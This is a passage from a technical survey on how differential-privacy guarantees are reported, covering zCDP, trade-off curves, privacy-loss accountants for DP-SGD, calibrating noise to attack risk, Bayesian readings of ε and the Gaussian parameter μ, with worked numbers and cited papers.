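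The same rule applies to zCDP, since ρ sets a bound at every order. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.5 beside the exact limit for Gaussian noise.

| False-positive rate | Exact maximum TPR, Gaussian noise | Limit from ρ = 0.5 alone | Limit from the converted pair (4.73, 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 39% | 48% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 84% | 89% | 99.6% |

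Summarizing the mechanism by ρ loosens the privacy bound moderately. Almost all the loss comes from converting ρ to an (ε, δ) pair, so a reader who has ρ is better off calculating attack limits directly from it.

The remaining gap between the second and third columns exists because a Rényi bound is only an upper limit, and mechanisms other than Gaussian noise also satisfy it. An exact Rényi curve would carry more information. *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that for two fixed output distributions the divergence is an integral over the privacy profile,

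e^((λ−1)·D_λ) = λ(λ − 1) ∫ e^((λ−1)ε) δ(ε) dε,

where ε runs over all real numbers, including negative ones. This is a Laplace transform, which can in principle be inverted, so knowing the divergence exactly at all orders, including complex ones, would determine the profile. Accountants produce bounds at a finite list of orders, which do not.

Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, asked what ρ implies about μ. A mechanism with Gaussian parameter μ always satisfies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, but the reverse fails. They found the smallest μ that every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies:

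μ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−t))), where t solves ρ = t · tanh(t/2).

Randomised response again reaches the limit. For ρ = 0.5, t is about 1.04 and μ is 1.28, compared with μ = 1 for the Gaussian mechanism with the same ρ. Converting μ to ρ and back therefore raises μ by 28% here. The increase is at least 25% and approaches 100% as ρ grows. Chen and colleagues also proved that converting each release to μ before combining them is better than adding the ρ values first. For two releases at ρ = 0.5, converting first gives a total μ of 1.82, compared with 1.86 for adding first.

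### Trade-off curves and privacy profiles

Dong and colleagues defined privacy by the trade-off curve itself. A mechanism satisfies f-differential privacy (f-DP) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, its trade-off curve is nowhere below a chosen curve f. The value f(α) is therefore a lower bound on the false-negative rate at a false-positive rate α. A function can serve as f if it is convex, continuous and non-increasing, and never exceeds 1 − α, the curve for random guessing. Pure, approximate and Gaussian differential privacy each correspond to a particular choice of f.

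*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) points out that the trade-off curve for two output distributions determines every measure of the distance between them that cannot increase when the output is processed. Rényi divergence of any order is one such measure.

Gomez and colleagues give the formula that turns a privacy profile into the equivalent trade-off curve:

f(α) = the largest value, over all ε, of max{0, 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − α)}.

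The curve is the upper edge of the straight-line limits that the pairs impose. The reverse formula is

δ(ε) = the largest value, over all α, of 1 − f(α) − e^ε · α.

Since 1 − f(α) is the highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of α, δ(ε) is the most by which an attacker's true-positive rate can exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate. For μ = 1 and ε = 1, this excess is largest at a false-positive rate of 6.7%, where the highest true-positive rate is 30.9%. Subtracting 2.718 × 6.7% leaves 12.7%, the δ of 0.127 given earlier. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) states the result as a one-to-one match between trade-off functions and privacy profiles.

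The match has one exception, which concerns the direction of the attacker's test. Terada and colleagues consider a mechanism that outputs 1 with probability 1/4 on one dataset and 1/2 on its neighbour. An attacker can test for the second dataset against the first or the reverse, and the maximum true-positive rate differs between the two tests. At a false-positive rate of 37.5%, the higher maximum is 58.3%. The mechanism's best f-DP curve and its profile both give 62.5%, because a single convex curve has to cover both directions. According to Terada and colleagues, Su and colleagues showed that for two fixed output distributions, the two one-directional profiles and the two one-directional trade-off curves determine each other. An author can therefore avoid the loss by publishing both directions.

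### How an accountant computes the curve

A modern accountant computes the profile of DP-SGD in five steps.

1. **Find a dominating pair.** This is a pair of simple distributions P and Q that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of one training step on any two neighbouring datasets. When neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, and the noise is measured in units of the clipping bound, Q is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. P is the same normal distribution with probability 1 − q, and one with mean 1 with probability q, since the record is in the batch only that often. The accountant also handles the reverse order, because adding and removing a record give different curves.
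2. **Work out the privacy loss.** The loss of an output y is L(y) = ln(P(y)/Q(y)), which here equals ln(1 − q + q · e^((2y−1)/(2σ²))). With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, a draw of 8 has a loss of about 0.006. Since y is random, L is a random quantity, known as the privacy loss random variable.
3. **Put the losses on a grid.** The accountant replaces the continuous distribution of L with a list of probabilities at evenly spaced values. Rounding every loss up ensures that the final figure can only overstate the leakage.
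4. **Add up the steps.** The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, and the distribution of a sum is the convolution of the separate distributions. Convolving 10,000 long lists directly would be slow. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, so the accountant transforms the list once, raises each entry to the 10,000th power, and transforms the result back.
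5. **Read off the profile.** For each ε, δ(ε) is the average of max{0, 1 − e^(ε−L)}, where L is now the total loss. The formula above then turns the profile into a trade-off curve.

The last formula also shows that δ is smaller than the chance that the total loss exceeds ε, because only losses above ε contribute and each contributes less than its full probability. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) describes the mistaken belief that δ bounds this chance as widespread, especially in applied work. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the loss is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. It exceeds 4.38 with probability about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times the δ of 10⁻⁵ at ε = 4.38.

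Rounding errors accumulate. With a grid spacing of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, rounding up can add as much as 1 to the total loss. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) instead splits a value between its two neighbouring grid points, keeping the average unchanged, when the result remains a valid bound. The error then shrinks with the square of the spacing. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2021) avoids a grid of losses by expressing the transform of the loss distribution as a formula and integrating it numerically.

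Researchers call such accountants "lossless", because converting their result into a pair or a curve loses nothing. The dominating pair can still be too pessimistic. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) studies DP-SGD with fixed-size batches, where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. A lossless accountant needs one pair of distributions that is the worst case for the entire profile. No single natural pair meets that requirement in this setting, so the accountant combines two into an artificial pair that is as bad as both. A Rényi accountant needs only the worst case at one order, so it can use a single, more realistic pair. Bok found that the Rényi accountant gave a smaller ε across a range of training settings, though not in all of them. A published curve is therefore sometimes only an upper bound on the attacker's success, and a better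 analysis may lower it.

### Should authors publish the whole curve?

The argument for publishing the whole curve is that it fully describes the limits on an attacker's error rates, and each reader can look up the false-positive rate that matters to her. Nobody has to choose a δ, so a dataset's size cannot change the apparent strength of a guarantee. Gomez and colleagues agree that the profile or the trade-off curve would be ideal, but consider it impractical. They want a report to consist of one or two numbers, to rank mechanisms by a budget parameter, and to represent real mechanisms accurately. In their assessment, full curves meet only the last requirement, while zCDP meets the first two. They score the accuracy of each format with a measure of regret, which a later section covers.

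Ranking mechanisms is difficult because their curves can cross, as the Laplace and Gaussian curves did in the previous section. The crossing is a real property of the mechanisms, and any single number that ranks them hides it. It still causes a problem for an organisation whose rules require the more private of two products, but the organisation could solve this by naming the range of false-positive rates it cares about. The problem is small for long training runs, since their curves approach the Gaussian shape.

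The objection about budgets is stronger. A regulator can set a limiting curve and require every release to stay within it, but a manager can't easily divide that curve among five teams. With ρ, she can give each team a fifth of the total. But this objection concerns internal accounting. Organisations can keep accounts in ρ, or in Rényi bounds at many orders, and still publish the curve of the finished release.

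Terada and colleagues also cite guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a function is harder to interpret and compare than a number. That is a good reason to leave curves out of a press release, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a technical appendix, which can include both a curve and a number. Gomez and colleagues themselves recommend reporting a tabulated profile or trade-off curve, alongside ε at a fixed δ, for mechanisms that a single Gaussian parameter describes poorly.

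The table can be short. This is the profile of the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, with every δ rounded up so that each pair remains valid:

| ε | δ(ε) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.0210 |
| 3 | 0.00154 |
| 4 | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 5.80 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 2.79 × 10⁻⁹ |

A reader can compute an upper bound on the true-positive rate from each row and use the lowest. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the lowest bound is 2.2%, compared with an exact maximum of 1.8%. At false-positive rates of 1% and 10%, it is within about one percentage point of the maximum. The largest gap is about five percentage points, near a false-positive rate of 15%, and adding a row at ε = 0.5 would remove most of it.

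Authors could instead tabulate the highest true-positive rate at several false-positive rates, which is easier to read. But linear interpolation between the entries underestimates the highest rate, because the true curve lies above the straight line between any two of its points. Interpolating between 9.2% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 39% at 10% gives about 22% at a rate of 5%, where the exact maximum is 26%. A table of (ε, δ) pairs errs on the safe side by overestimating the highest rate, so the best appendix would include both tables.

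The numbers also need some context:

- **The unit of privacy and the rule for neighbouring datasets.** *Beyond Membership* (2026) notes that most implementations define neighbours by adding or removing a record. This protects the fact that someone is in the data, whereas many applications need to protect an attribute, such as a label.
- **The sampling method.** Authors should name the one that the accountant assumed and the one that the training code used, since these often differ.
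- **The settings.** For DP-SGD these are the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps, along with the name and version of the accountant. Other researchers can then recompute the curve when a better analysis appears, or combine the release with a later one more tightly than a seven-row table allows.

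## Stating the guarantee as an attacker's chance of success

A trade-off curve leaves readers to find the point that matters to them. Some researchers prefer to choose a point and report the risk there, for example that an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% can detect at most 9% of the people in the data. Others report the maximum chance that an attacker recovers someone's record, or how far a release can shift an attacker's beliefs about one person. All these figures are guarantees rather than estimates from particular attacks, because theorems connect them to the trade-off curve or to ε.

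### Advantage, and what an average hides

Advantage is the largest value of TPR − FPR that any attack can reach. If an attacker sees equal numbers of members and outsiders, her best accuracy is the 50% she would get by guessing at random, plus half the advantage. For Gaussian noise the advantage is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. At μ = 1 this is 38%, so her accuracy is at most 69%. Advantage equals δ at ε = 0 on the privacy profile, so any accountant that computes the profile also gives the advantage. A reader who has only one (ε, δ) pair must use the looser bound (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). For the μ = 1 mechanism at (4.38, 10⁻⁵), this bounds the advantage at 97.5%.

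Accuracy and advantage are both averages over everyone the attacker tests. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members of a dataset and 10,000 outsiders. One attack identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it is right 50.25% of the time. A second attack picks up a faint signal about every person and is right 55% of the time, but it never gives the attacker much confidence about anyone. The second attack has the higher accuracy, even though only the first reveals with confidence that any particular person is a member.

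In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues objected to accuracy on these grounds and proposed reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% or lower. They found that most earlier attacks did poorly on that measure. Researchers who design attacks have largely adopted it. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new attack, treats the low-FPR results as primary and gives the area under the full TPR–FPR curve only for comparison with older work. That area has the same weakness as accuracy. A mechanism that publishes Alice's record with probability 1%, and nothing otherwise, has an area of 0.505, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. De Fondeville (2026) makes this point in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* with a similar mechanism that publishes one record at random.

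### Choosing the noise from a target risk

Engineers usually choose the noise in DP-SGD to meet a target (ε, δ), then derive the attack risk from that pair. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to calibrate the noise directly to the attack risk. The engineer sets the highest risk she will accept, and the software finds the smallest noise scale σ whose trade-off curve stays within that limit.

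The method uses the distribution of the total privacy loss, which modern accountants already compute. Let Y be the loss when the record is in the data and X the loss when it is not. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a trial value of σ.
2. Find the threshold that X exceeds with probability equal to the chosen false-positive rate. The best attack answers "in" when the loss is above this threshold.
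3. Compute the probability that Y falls at or below the threshold, which is the attacker's false-negative rate. Because the losses lie on a grid, the calculation also lets the attacker randomise when the loss equals the threshold exactly.
4. Raise σ if the attacker does too well, lower it if she does worse than the target allows, and repeat.

One pass takes about half a second, and the whole search takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps. For a target advantage, the threshold is zero, and the advantage is at most P[Y > 0] − P[X > 0].

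Suppose an organisation makes a single release with Gaussian noise and wants an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% to detect no more than 10% of members. If it sets the noise using an (ε, δ) pair with δ = 10⁻⁵, it needs e^ε × 0.01 to be about 0.10, so ε = 2.3, and Gaussian noise meets that pair at μ ≈ 0.57. The exact formula gives μ = Φ⁻¹(0.10) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 1.04. Using the pair therefore adds about 1.8 times as much noise, and the attacker can then detect at most about 4% of members, when the organisation would have accepted 10%.

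Kulynych and colleagues found reductions in noise of a similar size in simulated DP-SGD runs, up to half for the same target. They also fine-tuned the small version of the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of texts, and trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each model they calculated the limit on the attacker's success both ways and compared accuracy at equal stated risk. In one comparison on the GPT-2 task, the direct method gave an accuracy 18.3 percentage points higher. This gain comes entirely from a better calculation of the limit. The more accurate model has less noise and so gives less protection than the model the older method would have chosen, although each method proves the same level of risk for the model it chooses.

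Calibrating to advantage reduced the noise even more, by up to a factor of 3.5, but Kulynych and colleagues warn against it. Setting e^ε = 3 and δ = 0 guarantees an advantage of at most 0.5, and it also limits an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate to a true-positive rate of 30%. A mechanism that publishes the true answer to "Is Alice in the data?" half the time, and otherwise publishes nothing, has an advantage of exactly 0.5, so it meets the same target. But an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate then detects 60% of members, and she is certain about most of them. The increase is smaller with Gaussian noise, where an advantage of 0.5 corresponds to μ = 1.35 and allows a true-positive rate of 53% at the same false-positive rate.

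For this reason they recommend a target that combines a low false-positive rate with a maximum true-positive rate. A limit set at a false-positive rate of 1% also holds at every lower rate, because the attacker's best true-positive rate never rises as the false-positive rate falls. But such a limit does not rule out catastrophic failure. A mechanism that publishes a person's record 8% of the time would satisfy the 10% limit above. Kulynych and colleagues advise engineers who use such mechanisms to keep the conventional (ε, δ) with a tiny δ. DP-SGD cannot fail in this way, so the advice does not affect most machine learning.

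### One curve for several kinds of attack

Membership is often not the secret that people want to keep. Nearly everyone is in a census, for example, and what matters is whether an attacker can learn the answers. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extended the trade-off curve to three other attacks:

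- **Re-identification.** The attacker writes a description that fits the target's record and no other record in the data. They require the description to be rare, so that she cannot succeed by naming a common trait.
- **Attribute inference.** She names the value of one field in the record, such as a diagnosis.
- **Reconstruction.** She produces a whole record that is close enough to the true one, by a measure of distance chosen in advance.

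In each case the attacker knows every record except the target's, and has a probability distribution over what the target's record might be. Her baseline is the best chance of success she could have without seeing the output. If f is the mechanism's trade-off curve, then for all three attacks

chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The proof starts with one candidate for the target's record and the set of outputs that would lead the attacker to the right answer if that candidate were the true record. Let p be the probability of this set when the record is absent from the data. By the definition of f-differential privacy, its probability when the record is present is at most 1 − f(p). Because 1 − f is concave, the average of 1 − f(p) over all the candidates is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average p. This average p is the attacker's chance of success when the output is computed without the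 record. Such an output contains nothing specific to the record, so the chance is no higher than the baseline. The baseline therefore takes the place that the false-positive rate has in a membership attack.

Suppose the attacker wants to know in which of 100 equally populous districts someone lives. Without the release, she has a 1% chance of guessing correctly. If the release has μ = 1, her chance is at most 9.2%, which is also the limit on the true-positive rate of a membership attack with a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives the limit for other baselines at μ = 1.

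| Baseline | Highest chance of success | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8 |
| 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 99% | 99.96% | 1 |

The advantage is the attacker's largest possible gain across all baselines, here 38 points. An author who does not know what attackers will try can report that single number, but it is a crude guide to rare events. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) studies the general problem of bounding an average under one distribution by an average under another, and shows that a single worst-case gap is loosest near 0 and 1. At a baseline of 1%, adding the worst-case gap bounds the attacker's success at 39%, whereas the curve gives 9.2%.

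Earlier work derived reconstruction limits from Rényi divergence. The 2025 bound from Kulynych and colleagues, which uses the trade-off curve, was tighter than earlier bounds in all their comparisons. For the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, the upper bound on an attacker's gain in attribute inference is above 99 percentage points with the standard conversion from ε, 73 with a Rényi analysis, and 52 with the trade-off curve. In a GPT-2 sentiment task, they capped the worst-case gain at 15 points. Accuracy was 52% with the noise required under the Rényi analysis and 70% with the noise required under the trade-off curve. They have not proved that the new bound is the best possible, and they found a tighter one for attributes with only two values.

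Gains in success rate can also mislead when an attribute is rare. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. Even a release that printed every diagnosis, fully exposing the people with the disease, could raise her success rate by only 0.01 percentage points. For those people, the relevant measure is how strongly the attacker now suspects a particular person.

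### What ε lets an attacker believe

Statisticians who protect official data have used Bayes' rule for decades to study an attacker's chance of success. The attacker has a prior probability that someone is in the data and a posterior probability after seeing the release. The posterior odds (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") equal the prior odds times P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of the output y with and without that person's data. Pure differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 1, a prior of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%, and a prior of 50% to at most 73%. *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) traces this reading of ε to work by Abowd and Vilhuber in 2008. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and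 colleagues, 2022) extends such interpretations to approximate, Rényi, zero-concentrated and f-differential privacy.

An agency can use the odds rule in reverse to choose ε. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) describes a method in which the agency decides how much posterior risk it will tolerate at each level of prior risk, then derives ε from those limits. If an agency will let a 10% suspicion of membership grow to 25%, and a 50% suspicion to 70%, the odds may grow by a factor of 3 in the first case and 2.33 in the second. The smaller factor satisfies both limits, so ε = ln 2.33 ≈ 0.85.

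Agencies also have to decide whether to compare the posterior with anything, and if so with what. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between looking at the posterior alone, comparing it with the prior, and comparing it with what the attacker would have believed had the person stayed out of the data. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of taking part. In the smoking study mentioned earlier, an insurer's belief about a smoker rises sharply from prior to posterior even if she did not take part.

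Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, choose ε by comparing being in the data with staying out. They divide the odds that a person has a sensitive trait if she is in the data by the odds if she is not. The release can multiply this ratio by at most e^(2ε). The exponent is 2ε because the attacker compares two possible values of the record, "has the trait" and "does not", and the probability of the output under each can differ by a factor of up to e^ε from its probability without the record. For each ratio the attacker might start with, the agency states the largest multiple B it will accept, and it then sets ε to the smallest value of ½ ln B.

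Their example is a genetic study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, about half of them patients. The disease affects about 0.125% of the population, so an attacker who knows that someone took part can already put that person's odds of having it about 800 times higher than a stranger's. No noise in the published results can change that. The agency in the example accepts this attacker's odds being multiplied by up to 5, which gives ε ≈ 0.805. For an attacker who starts with even odds, it accepts only a doubling, which gives ε ≈ 0.347. It uses 0.347 to protect against both.

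The calculation is easy to explain to participants, but its result depends almost entirely on the agency's tolerance. The smallest B determines ε, so the prevalence of Crohn's disease has no effect on it. The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on the target. Pathiraja and Reiter note that this assumption can fail in small datasets or when records are related.

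These results hold for pure differential privacy. With δ above zero, the limit on beliefs can break for some outputs. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, treat the case in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. For an attacker with prior p, they show that the posterior is at most p multiplied by

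1/(p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)),

unless the output falls in a "bad region". This is the odds rule written as a ratio of probabilities. The ε in the formula must be somewhat larger than the one in the pair. For example, a pair of (1, 10⁻⁵) gives ε = 1.14 if each bad region may have a probability of up to 10⁻⁴. But each person who might have been in the data instead of the target adds a region. With 10,000 such people, simply adding up the probabilities gives 1, which guarantees nothing.

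For Gaussian noise, Sørensen and colleagues calculated the combined probability exactly and then simulated how often the limit on beliefs failed. They drew 1,000 datasets of 90 people from a population of 100 and made a million noisy releases of each. The calculated probability was about 1.5%, roughly a hundred times the observed failure rate. The gap closed when the dataset held 99 of the 100 people, leaving the attacker only two candidates. The simulations used δ of about 0.08 or more because failures at realistic values are too rare to simulate, so they provide little direct evidence about δ = 10⁻⁵.

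### Choosing a false-positive rate and a prior

De Fondeville proposes reporting the largest factor by which a release can multiply an attacker's belief, whatever her prior. This equals the largest value of TPR/FPR along the trade-off curve, which is e^ε for Laplace noise. For Gaussian noise it is infinite, because the ratio keeps growing as the false-positive rate shrinks, so he suggests ignoring false-positive rates below a floor such as 1% or 0.1%. At μ = 1, Kulynych and Honkela give a ratio of 9.2 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 18 at 0.1% and 55 at 0.001%. The next table combines these ratios with three priors to show the attacker's belief after a positive test.

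| Prior | After a positive test at FPR 1% | At FPR 0.1% | At FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.54% |
| 1% | 8.5% | 16% | 36% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Every entry describes the same mechanism, so an author could truthfully report a risk of 0.09% or of 98%. The most alarming column describes rare events, since at a false-positive rate of 0.001% the attacker detects about one member in 1,800.

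Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could exploit this freedom by picking an unrealistically low baseline, which would make a release look safer than it is, and they call for an open process to justify the choice. In their 2024 paper, they leave open which error rates to use and ask whether scientific conventions such as a 5% false-positive rate are compatible with data-protection law. The defence of risk figures is that an (ε, δ) pair also requires a choice. The value chosen for δ changes the result, as the earlier examples showed, and a δ of 10⁻⁸ does not correspond to anything an attacker is trying to do. Publishing the curve next to the risk figure removes most of the scope for manipulation, because readers can then use their own baseline. Terada and colleagues address a related problem, that the units are unfamiliar, by converting the limit at a stated false-positive rate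 back into an ε.

### Risk figures do not add up

A manager cannot use risk figures as a privacy budget, because the figure for one release does not determine the figure for several. Gaussian noise with μ = 1 limits an attacker to a true-positive rate of 9.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. So does a randomised response that truthfully answers "Is Alice in the data?" about 90% of the time. If Alice is not in the data, it still answers "yes" 9.8% of the time, so the attacker must disregard about nine in ten "yes" answers to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. When each mechanism is run twice, the limit rises to 18% for Gaussian noise and 81% for randomised response. Randomised response gives two "yes" answers less than 1% of the time if Alice is not in the data and 81% of the time if she is, so the attacker can act on every such pair.

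As with (ε, δ) pairs, the solution is to combine the full guarantees first and then convert the total into an attack risk. The 2024 calibration method works this way because it sets its target for the whole training run, not for each step. If one organisation publishes only a risk figure and another later wants to release statistics about the same people, the second needs the full curve to calculate the combined risk, unless it knows that the original mechanism was Gaussian and can solve for μ.

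### An attacker who knows everyone else

All these limits on attacks assume that the attacker knows every record except one. Critics can fairly object that few real attackers know that much, and that guarding against one who does reduces accuracy. De Fondeville agrees that the assumption leads to conservative settings. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which models with ε above 10 still resisted practical reconstruction.

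They reply that a limit on the strongest attacker also holds for every weaker one, including an attacker who has planted records in the data. De Fondeville adds that any milder assumption would have to specify what attackers do not know, and that information may become public after the release. He also gives cases in which an outsider might have nearly complete knowledge, such as a large health insurer that knows the HIV status of most of its customers.

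A bound that assumes a less informed attacker does not always give a lower risk. Kulynych and colleagues compared their re-identification bound with an existing one for attackers who know only the general distribution of the data. The existing bound gave the higher risk, and they suspect that its proof loses precision.

The assumption also favors the attacker in only one respect. The limit covers only one unit of privacy. If that unit is a document, a person whose address appears in 30 web pages gets much weaker protection than the stated limit.

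## Reporting one Gaussian parameter, tested on real algorithms

A risk figure at one false-positive rate is easy to read, but the figures for several releases cannot be added up. The parameter μ of Gaussian differential privacy limits the attacker's true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, and the total for several releases can be calculated from their separate values of μ. *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, a March 2025 paper by Gomez and colleagues, proposed that machine-learning researchers report μ instead of the (ε, δ) pair. The paper now has a milder title, and the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning accepted it for 2026.

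The proposal depends on real algorithms having nearly Gaussian trade-off curves. Plain Gaussian noise has a Gaussian curve by definition, but DP-SGD's curve is not exactly Gaussian because its batches are random. Gomez and colleagues computed the curves of real training runs and found them so close to Gaussian that one parameter describes them almost exactly.

### Three requirements for a report

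Gomez and colleagues judge the existing formats by three requirements. A report is concise if it consists of one or two numbers, one of them a budget. It is ordered if a smaller budget always means more privacy, and accurate if it describes common mechanisms well.

| Report | Concise | Ordered | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ε | yes | yes | no |
| One (ε, δ) pair | yes | no | no |
| Rényi bound at one order | yes | no | no |
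| ρ (zCDP) | yes | yes | no |
| Full privacy profile or trade-off curve | no | no | yes |
| μ | yes | yes | yes |

Only a full curve can be accurate for every mechanism, so the third requirement is limited to common practice in machine learning. A statistical office that mainly uses Laplace noise could reasonably fill in the last column differently.

As a budget, μ follows a simple rule, which *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) states together with the fact that no smaller total is valid in general. The total for several releases is the square root of the sum of the squared values:

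μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

When releases are combined, the squares of their μ values add up. Releases with μ = 0.6 and μ = 0.8 therefore combine to give μ = 1, and a manager with a total of μ = 1 can give each of five teams about μ = 0.45.

### Finding the smallest valid μ

For an algorithm such as DP-SGD, the procedure looks for the tightest Gaussian bound on the true curve.

1. An accountant computes the trade-off curve of the whole run. The result is a list of a few thousand points, each with a false-positive rate α and a false-negative rate β, and straight lines join them.
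2. For each point, the software calculates Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β). This is the μ of the Gaussian curve that passes through the point. The largest of these values is the μ to report.
3. As an optional check, the software calculates the regret, which measures how far the reported Gaussian curve lies from the true one.

For example, a point with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 38.7% lies on the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.28 − (−0.29) = 1.57. A larger μ means a lower curve, so the curve with the largest μ lies on or below every point in the list. It also lies below the straight lines between them, because a convex curve lies below any line that joins two of its points. The reported μ can therefore overstate the leakage but cannot understate it. The procedure takes seconds on an ordinary computer, and Gomez and colleagues have released a Python package for it, gdpnum.

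### What regret measures

Regret is the Δ-divergence of Kaissis and colleagues, applied to a mechanism's true curve and the curve that a report implies. It is the largest amount by which an attacker's error rate would fall if the mechanism were only as private as the report implies.

Gomez and colleagues treat μ as an essentially complete description when the regret is below 0.01. They chose that threshold because it limits the error in the attacker's advantage to two percentage points. An attacker who starts with even odds has an error rate of at least (1 − advantage)/2. A regret below 0.01 means that this minimum rate differs by less than 0.01 between the true and reported curves, so the advantages differ by less than 0.02. The reported curve is never above the true one, so any discrepancy can only overstate the risk.

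The threshold is less reassuring at low false-positive rates because it is an absolute amount. Gaussian noise with μ = 1 lets an attacker detect at most 1.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but a regret of 0.01 would by itself allow a report to put this limit at almost 11%. Gomez and colleagues therefore also plotted the curves on logarithmic scales, which magnify the low rates. In the DP-SGD runs they examined, the Gaussian curves followed the true ones closely at low rates too, but anyone applying the procedure to a new kind of mechanism would need to repeat that check.

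### A DP-SGD run on CIFAR-10

Their main example is a published run in which Soham De and colleagues trained a 40-layer image classifier on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 to 81.4% accuracy. The run used batches of about 16,384 images, a noise multiplier σ of 9.4 and 2,000 steps, and De and colleagues reported ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The procedure gives μ = 1.57, with a regret of about 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, an attacker can detect at most 61% of the members. That value of μ also implies an ε of about 7.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, slightly below the published 8. A reader who knew only this pair would have to allow for a true-positive rate of 99.95%. (A table in the paper prints μ = 1.3 for the models at ε = 8. That value would give a limit of 51%, and it disagrees with the paper's own conversion table, so 1.57 is the one to use.)

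Gomez and colleagues also computed the regret of the other formats on the same run. It was 21.7% for the (ε, δ) pair, 21.8% for ρ and 20.8% for the whole Rényi curve.

At μ = 1.57, an attacker who starts with even odds errs at least 21.6% of the time. A report that gave no guarantee would allow for an attacker who never errs, so its regret would be about 22%. The pair and ρ score little better, so by this measure they are almost worthless for this run. The pair is still informative at extremely low false-positive rates. At a rate of one in 100,000, it limits the attacker's true-positive rate to about 2%, compared with a true maximum of 0.35%.

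As in the earlier DP-SGD example, ρ does poorly because a single value has to cover the very high orders too, which for this run requires ρ ≈ 11.3. The regret reported for the Rényi curve is probably too high. Gomez and colleagues found the best conversion from Rényi bounds to attack limits slow and unstable, so they used a quicker approximate one. For this run the divergence at orders just above 1 is about 1.2, and that alone limits the attacker's advantage to 70%, compared with a true value of 57%. The regret of the Rényi curve should therefore be around 7%, which is still far worse than 0.1% but far better than an empty report.

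### Which algorithms μ describes well

Gomez and colleagues then varied the DP-SGD settings. They assumed that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, and that the algorithm draws each batch independently. Increasing the number of steps or the noise always improved the fit, but the sampling rate had no consistent effect. Their resulting rule of thumb is that the regret is below 0.01 when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and the algorithm runs for at least 400 steps.

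The rule summarises the settings they tried and is not a theorem. The CIFAR-10 run satisfies it easily, but the baseline run of Kaissis and colleagues, with a noise multiplier of 0.54 and 500 steps, does not. A team with similar settings would have to calculate the regret.

If an algorithm uses only Gaussian noise and no random sampling, it needs no accountant, because the composition rule gives its μ exactly, even over many steps. Several methods for private synthetic data and statistical modelling work this way. Gomez and colleagues also report that a single μ closely fits the algorithm used for the 2020 US Census.

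μ describes other mechanisms badly or not at all.

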